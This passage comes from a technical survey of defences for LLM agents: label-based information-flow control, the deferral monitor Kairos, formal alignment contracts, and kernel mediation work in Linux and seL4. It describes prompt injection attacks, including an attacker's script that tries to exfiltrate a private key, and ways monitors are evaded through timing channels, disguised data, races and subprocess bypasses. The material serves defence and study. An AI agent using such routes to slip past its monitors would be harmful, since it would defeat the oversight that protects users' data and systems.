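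In this basic form, the labels mark the agent's context as untrusted once it reads a single email, and the system then refuses consequential actions even if the user asked for them. FIDES addresses this by hiding data from the model. If a tool's result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Suppose the user wants her three latest emails forwarded to a colleague as a chat message. The model calls the email tool, receives a variable name, and calls the messaging tool with that name as the text. FIDES substitutes the emails' text when it makes the call. The model chose the action and the recipient without reading the untrusted emails, so a policy that permits untrusted text in the body allows the message.

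To summarize the emails, the model can pass the variable to a second, isolated model that has no tools. The summary goes into another variable. The first model can also restrict the answer to a limited form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email can carry only one bit of the sender's influence, so a policy may allow it where it would forbid free text.

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking enforces explicit secrecy. This means that for any path of tool calls the agent might follow, running that path on two data stores that differ only in their secrets gives identical public results. The guarantee does not cover what an observer learns from the choice of path. If the worker loads a public web page only when the file shows that the firm will be sold, an observer could infer the plan from the request, even though it contains no text from the file. Timing and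 message sizes, which are outside the proof's formal model, can also leak information.

FIDES therefore blocks some actions that would leak no information. A mail about opening hours that the worker writes after reading the secret file inherits the file's label, so FIDES blocks sending it to a customer even if the worker would have written the same words without reading the file. FIDES also permits some leaks through the agent's choices. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that would cover those leaks too, but judged it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any tool call that might write public data after any call that might have read secret data, much like the two-state automaton.

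In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material that agents read during simulated office tasks, FIDES stopped every attack when given suitable policies. With the policy checks switched off, practical attacks succeeded against all the designs tested, including FIDES, so the security came from the checks and not from hiding data. With the checks on, FIDES completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic agent using the same model, GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. With the checks off, its extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

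*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) groups FIDES with CaMeL, another 2025 system. Both keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context, following a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. This works well when the agent can choose its next step without reading the untrusted data. But if a user asks the agent to complete today's tasks from her to-do list, the planning model may have to read the list to know which tools it needs. If it does, its context gets the restrictive label again.

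### Deferring a decision in practice

The preprint *Kairos*, from October 2026, combines labels with the ability to delay actions. Its monitor releases an effect if the values that control it, such as the recipient or the command, come from trusted sources and the data it carries is cleared for the destination. It refuses whatever an explicit rule forbids. Otherwise, it defers the decision and, where it can, lets the agent continue in the meantime. *Kairos* describes this as the power of an edit automaton, which can suppress an effect and insert it later.

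In the paper's example, an agent follows an online guide to set up a software project. One step is to install a script that runs automatically whenever the agent saves a version of the code. This script comes from an attacker, but many legitimate projects use such scripts, so blocking them all would obstruct ordinary work. Kairos instead writes the script to a copy of the files that only the agent can see. When the agent next saves a version, the script runs and tries to send out the user's private key. The policy blocks that request. Because the trace now contains this evidence, Kairos discards the script, so it never reaches the user's real files.

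What Kairos can hold depends on the effect:

- It stages file changes in the copy and later applies or discards them together.
- It stalls web requests that only report success, and gives the agent a stand-in reply so that it can continue.
- It cannot hold requests that fetch content, because the agent needs the actual answer. It must decide on these before it sends them, as a stopping monitor would.
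- It does not hold the agent's replies to the user.

A refusal can also come after the agent has planned its next steps around a stand-in reply to a request that was never sent. Kairos cannot erase this from the agent's context, so it tells the agent that the action did not happen and that the rest of the task still stands. The prototype keeps only one group of held effects open at a time, so it must decide on that group early if another effect needs holding.

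The theorem about edit automata requires a program that can decide whether a finite execution is acceptable. No such program exists for "what the user wanted", so Kairos gives the deferred cases to an oracle, which can be a person or a second language model. The oracle cannot override a refusal by the policy, and if its output is unreadable, Kairos fails closed. But the oracle reads untrusted material as evidence and can be wrong, so Kairos does not guarantee that the monitor releases only the right effects. The researchers could only measure how often it does. Kairos does guarantee that no effect leaves the isolated environment before the monitor releases it, assuming the isolation has no other exits.

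The main comparison uses AgentDojo, with 97 tasks, 629 injection cases and GPT-4.1 as both agent and oracle. The strict monitor in the table uses Kairos's policy but refuses everything that Kairos would defer. Progent uses a language model to derive a policy from the task, then enforces that policy on tool calls.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
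| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| Strict monitor | about as many as with Kairos | 42.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% |

The strict monitor and Kairos differ only in how they handle doubtful effects, so comparing them measures the combined benefit of deferral and the oracle. Deferral and the oracle doubled the number of completed tasks with no measurable loss of security. When there was no attack, the policy released 83% of effects by itself, and the oracle wrongly refused one of the rest. Because the strict monitor lacked both deferral and the oracle, the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from waiting for more evidence and how much from asking a second model.

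Holding effects reduced utility more on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the agent must work out what to do as it goes. Attacks succeeded in 1.7% of cases, against the 37.8% reported for an undefended agent. But during attacks the agent completed only 37.1% of its tasks, compared with 55.5% without a defence. Later steps often depended on effects that Kairos was still holding. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

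On a third benchmark, AutoDojo, an attacking model rewrites its instructions over six rounds to get past the defence. It succeeded in 8.8% of cases against Kairos, 7.7% against Progent and 52.4% against an undefended agent. The attacks that worked against Kairos exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own. The attacking model could observe only whether each attempt worked, so an attacker who knew the oracle and its prompt might do better.

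Calls to the oracle increased token use by 17.7% in normal runs and 33.6% under attack. In separate measurements of the isolation layer, mediation added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each web request, negligible next to the time a model takes to respond.

The system's developers produced these figures, running each configuration once. The benchmarks simulate their tools inside one program, so there was no real boundary to guard. Instead, the developers used an adapter that passed each simulated call to the monitor. The runs tested the policy, the deferral and the oracle, but not whether an agent could bypass the monitor. None of the three benchmarks contains an attack whose steps are each legitimate.

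Kairos can also miss disguised data. It cannot look inside the agent, so it detects secrets by comparing outgoing text with what the agent has read, ignoring only differences in capitalization and spacing. If the worker wrote the customer list in its own code and mailed it to an address the user had supplied, the recipient would count as trusted and the policy would detect no secret, so Kairos would release the mail without consulting the oracle. The paper's claims about which effects are released do not cover agents that deliberately disguise data.

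## A proof that holds whatever the agent does

Companies sometimes hire people to attack their websites so they can fix weaknesses before a criminal finds them. An AI agent doing this work should be able to break into the client's systems but unable to touch anyone else's. Training the model to refuse all attacks would make it useless for the job. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, a May 2026 preprint, David, Guarnieri and Gervais instead write the job's limits into a formal contract. They prove that a monitor enforces the contract for every agent, including one trying to violate it.

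### Events and contracts

The monitor bases its decisions on effects and needs no information about the agent's reasoning. David and colleagues start with a finite list of effect classes, written Σ. Their web-testing example has three: NET for network requests, FS for file access, and EXEC for running a program. Each class has its own parameters. A network request has a destination, a port, a transport protocol, a size in bytes and usually a method, such as GET, which fetches a page. A file access has a path and a mode (read, write or execute), and a program start has the program's hash and arguments.

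An event is a tuple ⟨σ, *p*, *t*, *i*⟩, where σ is the effect class, *p* the parameters, *t* the time when the monitor handles the event, and *i* the agent. A trace is a finite sequence of events. One tool call can produce several events, and the monitor decides on each separately.

The contract defines a scope *S*, lists of allowed and forbidden effects, a budget *B*(*r*) for each resource *r*, and a rule *D* about which kinds of data may go where. It also includes two functions for keeping accounts. The function cost gives the amount of a resource that an event uses, and flows gives the kinds of data that an event discloses and their destinations. An event *e* is admissible after a trace τ if it passes five tests:

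| Test | Condition | In the web-testing contract |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The target of *e* is in *S* | The destination is one of the client's hosts under example.com |
| Allowed | The effect is on the allowed list | It is a GET or HEAD request over TCP, the usual transport for web pages |
| Not forbidden | The effect is not on the forbidden list | It is not a file access or a program start |
| Budget | The cost of *e* plus the cost of all events in τ is at most *B*(*r*), for every tracked resource | The agent makes at most 10,000 requests |
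| Disclosure | *D* permits every data flow in flows(*e*) | Vulnerability reports may go to a dashboard |

A HEAD request asks for information about a page without fetching the page. The forbidden list makes no difference in this contract, because the allowed list already leaves out files and programs. It would matter if someone widened the allowed list, because an effect on both lists is forbidden.

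An event must pass all five tests. The contract permits the agent to disclose vulnerability reports to the dashboard, but a web service would normally receive such a report in a POST request, which the allowed list does not include. The operators would have to add a rule for it.

A trace satisfies the contract if each of its events was admissible after the events before it.

### Four requests and a budget

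In the example, the agent attempts four requests:

| | Method | Destination | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GET | api.example.com | admitted |
| 2 | HEAD | login.example.com | admitted |
| 3 | GET | api.example.com | admitted |
| 4 | GET | admin.example-corp.com | refused |

The fourth request follows a redirect, a reply that sends a website's visitor to another address. The request uses an allowed method and almost none of the budget has been used, but example-corp.com is outside the scope. A model could easily conclude from the name that the site belongs to the client, but the monitor checks only whether the destination is in the contract.

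A scope written as a pattern of names could be unsafe, because whoever controls a name can point it at a different machine. An attacker might point a name under example.com at a computer inside the testers' network. Before the contract takes effect, a compiler turns the pattern into a list of addresses and ports that stays fixed for a stated period. It rejects private network addresses unless someone has explicitly listed them. Websites also load scripts and images from other companies' hosts. The contract has to include those hosts too, perhaps with stricter rules, or the monitor will refuse the requests.

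The budget test depends on the trace so far. Every request counts as 1 toward the budget, so if the monitor has admitted 9,999 requests, it will admit one more GET request to api.example.com and refuse the next. The two requests can be identical except for their timestamps, so no rule about single requests could enforce this limit. The monitor can keep a running total instead of adding up the whole trace each time.

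Refused requests do not enter the trace, so they do not count against the budget. The budget covers the whole job, and the basic contract language has no limit on requests per minute. An agent could send all 10,000 requests in one minute and perhaps overload a small website without breaking the contract. A rate limit, or a rule allowing testing only at night, would require extending the language.

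### The soundness theorem

Let *P* be the finite sequence of events that the agent attempts. Let Run(*P*) be the sequence that remains once the monitor has refused every inadmissible event. In the example, *P* contains four requests and Run(*P*) the first three. The soundness theorem states that Run(*P*) satisfies the contract for every finite *P*. The proof is by induction:

1. If the agent has attempted nothing, the trace is empty and contains no event that could break the contract.
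2. Suppose the trace so far, τ, satisfies the contract, and the agent attempts an event *e*.
3. If *e* fails a test, the monitor refuses it. The trace is still τ, which satisfies the contract.
4. If *e* passes all five tests, the monitor adds it to the end of τ. The earlier events remain admissible, because nothing before them has changed, and *e* was admissible after τ. The longer trace therefore satisfies the contract too.
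5. Repeating steps 2 to 4 for each attempt covers all of *P*.

The proof makes no assumption about where *P* comes from, so it holds whether the source is a well-behaved model, a model following a stranger's instructions, or a program written to break the contract. It also holds if the agent changes its plan after each refusal, because whatever the agent attempts is still a finite sequence, and the theorem covers every finite sequence.

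The monitor is also transparent. If every event in *P* is admissible after the ones before it, the monitor admits them all and Run(*P*) equals *P*.

David and colleagues also prove that if a finite trace breaks the contract, some finite beginning of it already does. This result is weak as stated, because every finite trace counts as a beginning of itself. But under their definition no later event can repair a violation, so contracts behave like the safety properties that a monitor can enforce by stopping execution. David and colleagues make this claim only for finite traces.

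### The Effect Observability Assumption

Run(*P*) is a mathematical object. For the theorem to apply to a real system, the effects in the world must match it, and David and colleagues call this the Effect Observability Assumption. It places three obligations on whoever deploys the system:

1. **Mediation:** every effect in a class on the list reaches the monitor before it happens, and does not happen if the monitor refuses it.
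2. **Extraction:** the software that turns actions into events reports the class, the parameters and the agent correctly.
3. **Disclosure:** flows(*e*) includes every disclosure that the operators have chosen to model.

The mediation obligation requires complete mediation for the listed classes, and an argument about routes is one way to establish it. The other two obligations can fail even if every action passes the monitor. If the extraction software reports a request to api.example.com but the connection goes to another machine, the monitor applies the correct rule to false information. An operator who wants to limit traffic in bytes has a related problem, because the monitor must decide before the request leaves, when the size of the reply is unknown. The operator must therefore reserve an amount in advance or record the reply as a separate event.

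The disclosure obligation covers only what the operators chose to model, so they can meet it in full and still leave out a type of disclosure. The same limit applies to the event's parameters. The network event contains the host but not the page, so a request for the client's administration page looks the same as a request for its home page. A client who wanted to keep the agent away from the administration page would have to add a parameter for the page.

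Other proofs about agents have similar conditions. *PACE* (2026), which tracks where an agent's data came from, has a theorem about stopping protected data from reaching unsafe effects. The theorem assumes the deployment has registered every effect through which this could happen. Without that assumption, it covers only the boundaries the deployment labelled correctly.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), on agents in regulated finance, lists five failures that would void its compliance theorem:

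- a tool path that bypasses the gate
- a log format that lacks a field the tests need
- an oracle that gives a wrong answer
- a proxy on the wrong side of the border within which data must stay
- a ledger that someone can alter.

After any of these failures, the procedure may certify a case as complete although it breaks the rules.

### What Lean checked

Lean verified the soundness theorem for the monitor as a mathematical function. It also verified that the monitor always gives the same result for the same sequence of attempts, and that a program can decide admissibility if it can evaluate the contract's individual rules. It did not verify the Effect Observability Assumption, which concerns real tools, networks and machines. Nor did it verify the running-time estimates, which are argued on paper and leave out the work of parsing requests, looking up addresses and computing hashes.

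David and colleagues developed the formal model but not a working enforcement system, so the Lean proof would not reveal a programming mistake in the monitor. The trusted computing base contains the monitor's code, the points at which the monitor intercepts effects, and the contract, but not the language model.

Formal checking can still find errors in the specification. *PerMIT* (2026), on protecting agents' persistent memory, reports that its researchers corrected their specification while translating it into Lean. They document ten differences in modelling and identify the parts of the argument that are proved only on paper, such as how some approvals carry over from an aborted step.

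### Combined contracts and changing systems

A testing job may have to follow both the client's contract and the testing company's own policy. David and colleagues define a combined contract that applies the stricter rule wherever the two differ. An effect must be in both scopes and on both allowed lists, and on neither forbidden list. Both contracts must permit each disclosure. If the client allows 10,000 requests and the company 4,000, the combined limit is 4,000. Lean checked the proof that every trace that satisfies the combined contract also satisfies both originals.

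This works only if both contracts track the same resources and use the same cost and flows functions, because the combined contract takes all of these from the first contract. If the client counted requests and the company counted bytes, the combined contract would track only requests, and the limit on bytes would be lost.

A related theorem covers refinement, where one contract is at least as strict as another in every respect and both use the same accounting rules. A trace that satisfies the stricter contract also satisfies the looser one. The testing company can therefore narrow one agent's scope without proving again that the agent keeps to the client's contract.

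Systems also change while they run, for example when an agent starts a sub-agent or an operator replaces a tool. David and colleagues represent each arrangement of the system as a state *G* and each change as a rule that turns one state into another. They then assume three things:

1. The system starts in a safe state.
2. Every rule turns a safe state into another safe state.
3. Every trace that a safe state can produce satisfies the contract.

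So after any finite number of changes, the system is still safe and its traces still satisfy the contract. David and colleagues call this section of their paper "assumption plumbing" because the difficult work is establishing the assumptions. They also give a simple concrete model in which each state has a switch for mediation, and "safe" means that the switch is on. Lean confirmed that the switch stays on if no rule turns it off. But an operator cannot use the model to determine whether starting a sub-agent on a third machine would turn the switch off, so somebody has to examine that change in the real system.

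The contract stays fixed throughout a job. Suppose the client confirms halfway through that it owns example-corp.com and wants the agent to test that site too. David and colleagues suggest that an operator could approve such a change with a digital signature, but they leave the theory of changing contracts to later work.

### Why no procedure can certify every tool

No program can correctly determine, for every tool, whether it could attempt a forbidden effect, though an operator might want to check this before installing a new tool and reject any that could.

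Suppose such a program existed. For any computation, we could build a tool that ignores its input, runs the computation, and then tries to delete a file. If deleting files is forbidden, the tool attempts a forbidden effect exactly when the computation finishes. The certifying program could therefore determine whether any computation will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that, so the certifying program cannot exist.

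Lean checked only the part of this argument showing that if one can translate an undecidable problem into the certification of tools, then certification is also undecidable. David and colleagues describe the tool's construction in prose. Full certification would be at least as hard, because a tool that never attempts a forbidden effect might still exceed its budget or leave its scope.

The result rules out any procedure that gives the right answer for every tool. A cautious analysis can approve the tools it can show are harmless and reject the rest, but it will also reject some harmless ones. The monitor avoids the problem by waiting until the tool attempts an action, then deciding whether to allow that one action.

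The proof-carrying contracts of Ciliberto and colleagues avoid it in a different way. Their clauses can be statements whose truth no program can decide in general, because the Airlock only has to check the agent's proof. If the agent doesn't find a proof in time, even a safe call does not run. In an alignment contract, every attempt gets an answer, but the operators can use only rules that a program can always evaluate.

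A new tool can also bypass the monitor by loading code into the core of the operating system or controlling hardware directly. It can then cause an effect that never reaches the monitor as an event. The theorem about Run(*P*) is still true, but Run(*P*) no longer describes what happened. David and colleagues therefore require operators to run new tools in sandboxes where only the monitored interface is open.

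*Stop Means Stop* (2026), which studies the stop and approval controls of agent frameworks, describes a restriction of this kind for network traffic. The operating system's core blocks the tool's process from connecting to anything except the gate that makes the decisions. The paper claims this protection only for the channels it lists.

### The observation boundary

If two actions look identical to a monitor but require different decisions, the monitor cannot decide both correctly, as Zhang and colleagues proved for approval records. Here, a request containing ordinary text and one containing a stolen password produce the same event if their destination, method, size and time match. A monitor that receives only these events therefore cannot enforce "no passwords may leave" both soundly and transparently.

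David and colleagues put four kinds of requirement outside the reach of their monitor:

- **Payload content:** the text inside a request or a file is not part of the event.
- **Timing:** an agent could send a secret by waiting one second for a 0 and two seconds for a 1. Events have timestamps, but the basic contract has no rules about them.
- **Intent:** a hired tester and a thief might send exactly the same requests.
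- **Liveness:** "the agent will eventually find a vulnerability" never fails at a definite moment.

Operators could loosen some of these limits by adding timing rules or forcing requests to leave at regular intervals. They could also include the text of each request in its event, but then someone would have to define which texts disclose a secret. Refusing events cannot enforce a liveness requirement, however much information the monitor has. The monitor also cannot delay an event and release it later, as the one in *Kairos* can.

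David and colleagues suggest a second layer to check the contents of messages by examining tool calls before they become events. It could look for suspicious text, classify what the agent seems to be doing, or ask a person to decide. An attacker may be able to fool this layer, so the theorem does not rely on it. David and colleagues did not measure how many attacks it would stop or how many legitimate requests it would block.

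They also give a general boundary theorem for monitors that can only allow or refuse events. A behaviour is enforceable exactly when the monitor's observations are enough to recognise it and every violation has a finite witness. The theorem assumes both directions of this equivalence, so it is mainly a statement of what would have to be proved. The two requests above illustrate why the observations must be sufficient. Proving the other direction requires constructing a suitable monitor or showing that a given one works.

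### How much the theorem proves

One could object that the soundness theorem is nearly true by construction, because the monitor admits an event if it passes five tests, and a trace satisfies the contract if each of its events passed the same tests.

This is fair as a description of the mathematics. The induction takes a few lines, and checking it in Lean doesn't make it deeper. But the proof is useful in practice because operators only have to show that the events are accurate, that the monitor works and that nothing bypasses it, and write a contract that forbids what they want to prevent. Showing those three things is a difficult but familiar kind of engineering problem, whereas no known method can show that a language model will behave well under every possible input.

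David and colleagues describe their result as "effect-constrained execution", conditional on the Effect Observability Assumption. They warn that treating it as a guarantee of universal agent safety would miss attacks outside that assumption. They also acknowledge that the monitor enforces whatever contract it is given, including a badly written one.

The simple proof assumes that events arrive one at a time and that the monitor always has the complete history, but these assumptions do not always hold for real monitors. Suppose a monitor has admitted 9,999 requests and two more arrive together. If the monitor reads the total for both requests before updating it, each seems to be the 10,000th, so the monitor admits both. This breaks the contract, even though every request passed through the monitor.

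*Stop Means Stop* concentrates on problems of this kind. It proves that the core of its gate keeps its required properties when requests and decisions from several connections overlap, and shows that the core can rebuild the necessary records after a crash damages its log. A model checker, which explores the possible states of a design, covered 804,357 states for the overlapping requests. The paper calls this the non-trivial half of its result. Its statements about the gate's decisions hold without conditions, but its claims about preventing effects in a real system depend on complete mediation.

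An agent can also cause harm without breaking its contract. GET requests are only supposed to fetch information, but a badly built website might delete a customer's record whenever someone opens a certain link. The agent could open that link with an allowed request to an allowed host. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that rules about permitted calls need a separate argument that those calls have safe consequences. In their framework, the clause "no customer record disappears" would block this request if the description of the GET tool included the possible deletion.

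Even then, the written requirement may not match what people intended. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. They suggest using an agent to search for outcomes that satisfy the contract but would surprise the people signing it.

For the assumptions that remain, they recommend writing down who answers for each one and what supports it. The support can be a proof, a commitment by a named party, a measure that reduces the risk, or a decision to accept the risk. In the web-testing job, the client could answer for the list of hosts and the testing company for the sandbox. The company could test the extraction software against requests with known contents. If nobody inspects the contents of allowed requests, both sides would have to accept the risk that the agent hides data in them.

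## Checking real systems for unmediated paths

A proof that a monitor enforces its contract, even one checked in Lean, applies to a running system only if every listed effect reaches the monitor. Somebody has to establish that from the system's actual code and configuration. Operating system researchers have worked on this problem for decades. Some searched the Linux kernel for missing checks, and others built seL4, a kernel small enough for a mathematical proof.

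### Authorization hooks in Linux

The Linux Security Modules framework lets an administrator choose which access policy the kernel enforces. Developers insert authorization hooks into the kernel's code just before sensitive operations. Each hook calls the chosen policy module, which allows or refuses the operation.

The checks could sit at the system call interface, which every request from a program has to cross, instead of deeper in the kernel. Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002), in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, explain that a check at that boundary applies to the file named in the request, and another file may take its place before the kernel acts. A hook deeper in the kernel can check the very object that the kernel is about to use. But there is no single boundary inside the kernel, because any function may access sensitive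 data, and developers had placed the hooks by hand, so it was harder to show that none was missing.

Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, searched for missing hooks by static analysis, which examines a program's text without running it. They chose twelve kinds of data structure, including files, sockets and shared memory, and treated every read or write of a field in one of them as an operation that needs a hook. They then used CQUAL, a tool that attaches extra labels to the variables in a C program:

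1. Every variable that refers to one of these structures starts out as "unchecked".
2. A hook that authorizes the object changes the label to "checked".
3. A function that operates on the structure accepts only "checked" variables.

If a chain of function calls leads to the operation without passing through a hook, CQUAL reports a type error because an "unchecked" variable reaches a function that requires a "checked" one. The analysis also covers chains of calls that no test has triggered.

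The kernel has too many such variables to label by hand, so the researchers modified a compiler to find them and wrote scripts to insert the labels. CQUAL gives a variable the same label throughout a function, so the scripts make the code use a new variable after each hook. This is valid only if the program cannot skip the hook, as it could if the hook were inside a conditional statement. The modified compiler found a few such cases, which the researchers handled by hand.

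The analysis produced 524 type errors in four parts of Linux 2.4.9, and most were false alarms. Many of these came from functions that only count an object's users or set its fields to zero, which needs no authorization. The researchers identified these functions by hand and ran the analysis again without them.

| Part of the kernel | Type errors | Without the harmless functions |
|---|---|---|
| File system | 73 | 37 |
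| Memory management | 18 | 14 |
| Networking | 431 | 73 |
| Communication between processes | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **524** | **126** |

Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger demonstrated an exploit for one of the errors. When a program asked to lock a file, the kernel authorized the request and then looked up the file again by its number. The program could change which file the number referred to between these steps, so the kernel could lock a different file from the one the hook had checked. Later kernel releases fixed the fault. The researchers point out that tests with ordinary programs would probably have missed it, because such programs do not switch files at that moment.

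Some hooks really were missing, but CQUAL can't determine whether the policy requires a hook, so people had to decide whether each absence was a fault. For example, the kernel checks each ordinary read of a file, but a program that has mapped the file into its memory can keep reading it even if the file's permissions change. The framework's developers regarded the check on each read as optional and documented the difference. Similarly, when a program crashes and the kernel saves its memory to a file, the kernel checks the creation of the file but not the writes that follow, although it would check the same writes from a user's program.

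The analysis could also miss real gaps. It ignored global variables, which made up less than 2% of the controlled objects. When the code copied a field from a larger structure into a "checked" variable, CQUAL treated the field as checked too. The researchers also assumed that the twelve kinds of structure were the only way to reach sensitive data, and left testing that assumption to other work. So even a run without type errors would not have proved complete mediation.

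A hook can also check for the wrong permission. Before deleting a file from a directory, for example, the kernel should check for permission to enter the directory, to write to it and to remove the file. CQUAL can test for this if each permission has its own label, but someone has to list the permissions each operation needs.

Edwards and colleagues worked out these requirements by observing a running kernel. They added code that recorded each hook and each sensitive operation, assumed that most hooks were in the right place, and looked for operations whose checks varied when they should not have. This uncovered three bugs in the file system's hooks, which developers have since fixed. The method covers only code that the tests run. It would also tend to miss a check that is absent everywhere, because the operation would be treated the same way each time.

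Later work automated more of the process. *Automatic Placement of Authorization Hooks in the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha, 2005) presents a way to place the hooks automatically. *AutoISES* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues) infers security rules from code, because having to write them by hand had limited earlier tools. The inferred rules reflect checks that programmers have already written, so they are unlikely to reveal a kind of operation that nobody thought to protect.

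A static analysis is at least easy to repeat. The CQUAL analysis took about 40 minutes on a 667 MHz computer, including three builds of the kernel. The researchers also applied it to a newer version of Linux with little manual work beyond sorting out false alarms. The firm would need to run a similar analysis each time it updated its agents' software.

### The seL4 integrity proof

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating system core that provides only a few basic services, such as memory, messages between programs and access control. To use a service, a program must present a capability, a token that names an object and the rights the program has over it. The kernel keeps capabilities in protected memory, so programs cannot forge them.

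Because seL4 controls access through capabilities, one can calculate what a program can affect from the kernel's records, whereas in Linux one has to search the kernel's code for every operation and its checks. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, 2011) defines the calculation. It includes the capabilities that a program holds and less obvious sources of authority, such as memory mappings and a message that the program is still waiting to send. The result is a graph whose arrows have labels such as "read", "write", "send" and "receive".

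The system's designer draws a second graph, the policy, as an upper limit. Let *A*(*s*) be the set of arrows in the kernel's state *s*, and *P* the set in the policy. Suppose a program calls the kernel and the state changes from *s* to *s*′. If *A*(*s*) ⊆ *P*, then Sewell and colleagues prove two properties:

- **Authority confinement:** *A*(*s*′) ⊆ *P*, so the call creates no authority beyond the policy.
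- **Integrity:** every difference between *s* and *s*′ is one that *P* permits the calling program to make.

Confinement restores the condition after each call, so both properties hold over any number of calls. The proof does not depend on the program's code, so it applies even if the program is malicious or as large as a complete copy of Linux.

Suppose the firm runs its worker and its payment gateway on one seL4 machine. Apart from its own memory, the worker has only the right to send messages to the gateway, and only the gateway can use the network card. The worker's only route to the network in the policy graph is then through the gateway, and the firm can check this once. While the system runs, the kernel keeps all authority within that graph, including that of any sub-agent the worker starts on the machine.

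The theorems require that the policy not give the program in question complete control over another component. If one program can pass capabilities to another in messages, the policy must also treat the two as a single component. For instance, if the worker's channel to the gateway could carry capabilities, the theorems would no longer guarantee separation between the worker and the gateway.

Trusted components may need more authority than these conditions allow. Sewell and colleagues describe a device that connects a terminal to either of two networks and must not let information flow between them. A small manager program, which has access to both networks, replaces the router each time the user switches. The theorems establish limits on the router, an untrusted copy of Linux, but the manager needs a separate proof. The firm's gateway would also need separate scrutiny, because the theorems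 show only that the worker's network traffic must go through it, not that it makes the right decisions.

The starting configuration must also be right. If someone gives the worker a capability for the network card at start-up, *A*(*s*) is not within *P*, and the theorems do not apply. Sewell and colleagues left certifying the initial set-up to future work.

The proof covers the kernel's C code, which a compiler must translate into processor instructions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports a further proof that the translated code behaves as the C code requires. Both proofs assume that the hardware works correctly. A proof about software cannot establish that a chip enforces the memory limits the kernel sets, or that a faulty network card never writes to memory on its own.

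Integrity also covers only changes, so it would protect the firm's payment records from the worker but would not keep the customer list secret. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues later proved an information-flow property for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. All of these guarantees apply only within the machine, so if the bank accepts the payment password from any computer, seL4 cannot control a request sent from another one.

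The integrity proof took about ten person-months and 10,500 lines of proof script, and it relied on an earlier proof that the kernel's code matches its specification. It found no integrity violations. An earlier proof had found a few access control faults in the specification, which the developers fixed by removing rights that made little sense, such as read-only access to a thread.

### Counting the paths from an agent to a system

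Evidence about agent systems is newer and comes mostly from developers who examine their own designs. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a mediator for tool calls that use the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to tools. The mediator is part of the kernel of Anima OS, an experimental operating system that Son wrote. Agents run in a sandbox as WebAssembly, a code format in which a program can call only the functions its host provides.

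In the paper's first version, Son claimed that Anima OS had 123 paths from agents to the system and that the mediator covered all of them. Son withdrew this claim in a July 2026 revision and reported that a test program inside the running system had found 59 paths, 43 of them mediated.

| Kind of path | Total | Mediated | Need no decision, according to Son | Unmediated access to a resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
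| Functions open to sandboxed agents | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Registered tools | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| System calls | 21 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| **Total** | **59** | **43** | **10** | **6** |

Of the ten paths that need no decision, five only read information such as the list of tools, and five touch no protected resource. A system's owner might think the reads do need a decision if the information were confidential. The six remaining system calls store and fetch data, or send and receive messages. If the sandbox works, agents inside it cannot make system calls, so these gaps seem to concern programs outside it. Son acknowledges that the compiler the sandbox depends on has had faults that let code escape. The paper now claims complete mediation only for the sandbox functions and the tools.

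The test program checked each of the 20 tools by submitting a trial call to the mediator without running the tool. This confirms that the mediator reaches a decision, but not that the tool would wait for it. Son relies on the structure of the code to show that the tool would wait. Sandboxed programs cannot directly call the function that runs the tools, and the only route to it goes through the mediator. The count covers only calls in which the program waits for a result. Son's reasoning does not cover attacks on the kernel itself, tampering with the hardware, timing channels or memory that several agents share. If several processes run at once, a call's arguments may also change after the mediator checks them but before the tool uses them.

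The mediator, which relies partly on a language model, can also make wrong decisions on paths it covers. In a test with 101 tool calls labelled by Son, it allowed 7 of 37 dangerous calls and refused 9 of 64 harmless ones. The language model also makes it very hard to meet Anderson's third requirement, that the mediator be small enough to verify. The default model has about seven billion parameters and runs inside a kernel of about 194,000 lines of code, about 22 times the size of seL4's C code.

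### Testing for equivalent routes

A list of paths does not show which of them lead to the same effect. *Who Holds the Pen?* (September 2026) addresses this with a closure audit, which searches for other routes to the effect of each protected action. The paper's system, SpecHarness, turns an agent's written instructions into obligations that software can check, such as the shape and data type of an array the agent must produce. For the audit, the researchers first map the agent's possible routes as a graph, then try to bypass the authorization procedure.

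They ran 1,628 test cases and found 11 bypasses:

| Kind of test | Cases | Bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 220 | 0 |
| Malformed request | 220 | 0 |
| Permission token with the wrong scope | 220 | 0 |
| Expired permission token | 220 | 0 |
| Alternate path | 176 | 2 |
| Fallback path | 176 | 2 |
| Path handling | 264 | 3 |
| Subprocess | 132 | 4 |

The 880 cases in the first four rows tested the authorization procedure itself, and it passed them all. Every bypass occurred in the other 748 cases, most often through subprocesses, so an audit limited to the first 880 would have found no bypasses.

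Of the 250 obligations, 110 (44%) qualified for preventive mediation, in which the system authorizes an action before it runs. For the other 140, the agent acts first in an isolated environment, and a validator examines the result before the system accepts it. One surface (a tool or another way for the agent to act) can support several obligations, so the 11 bypasses do not correspond one-to-one with the 140 obligations.

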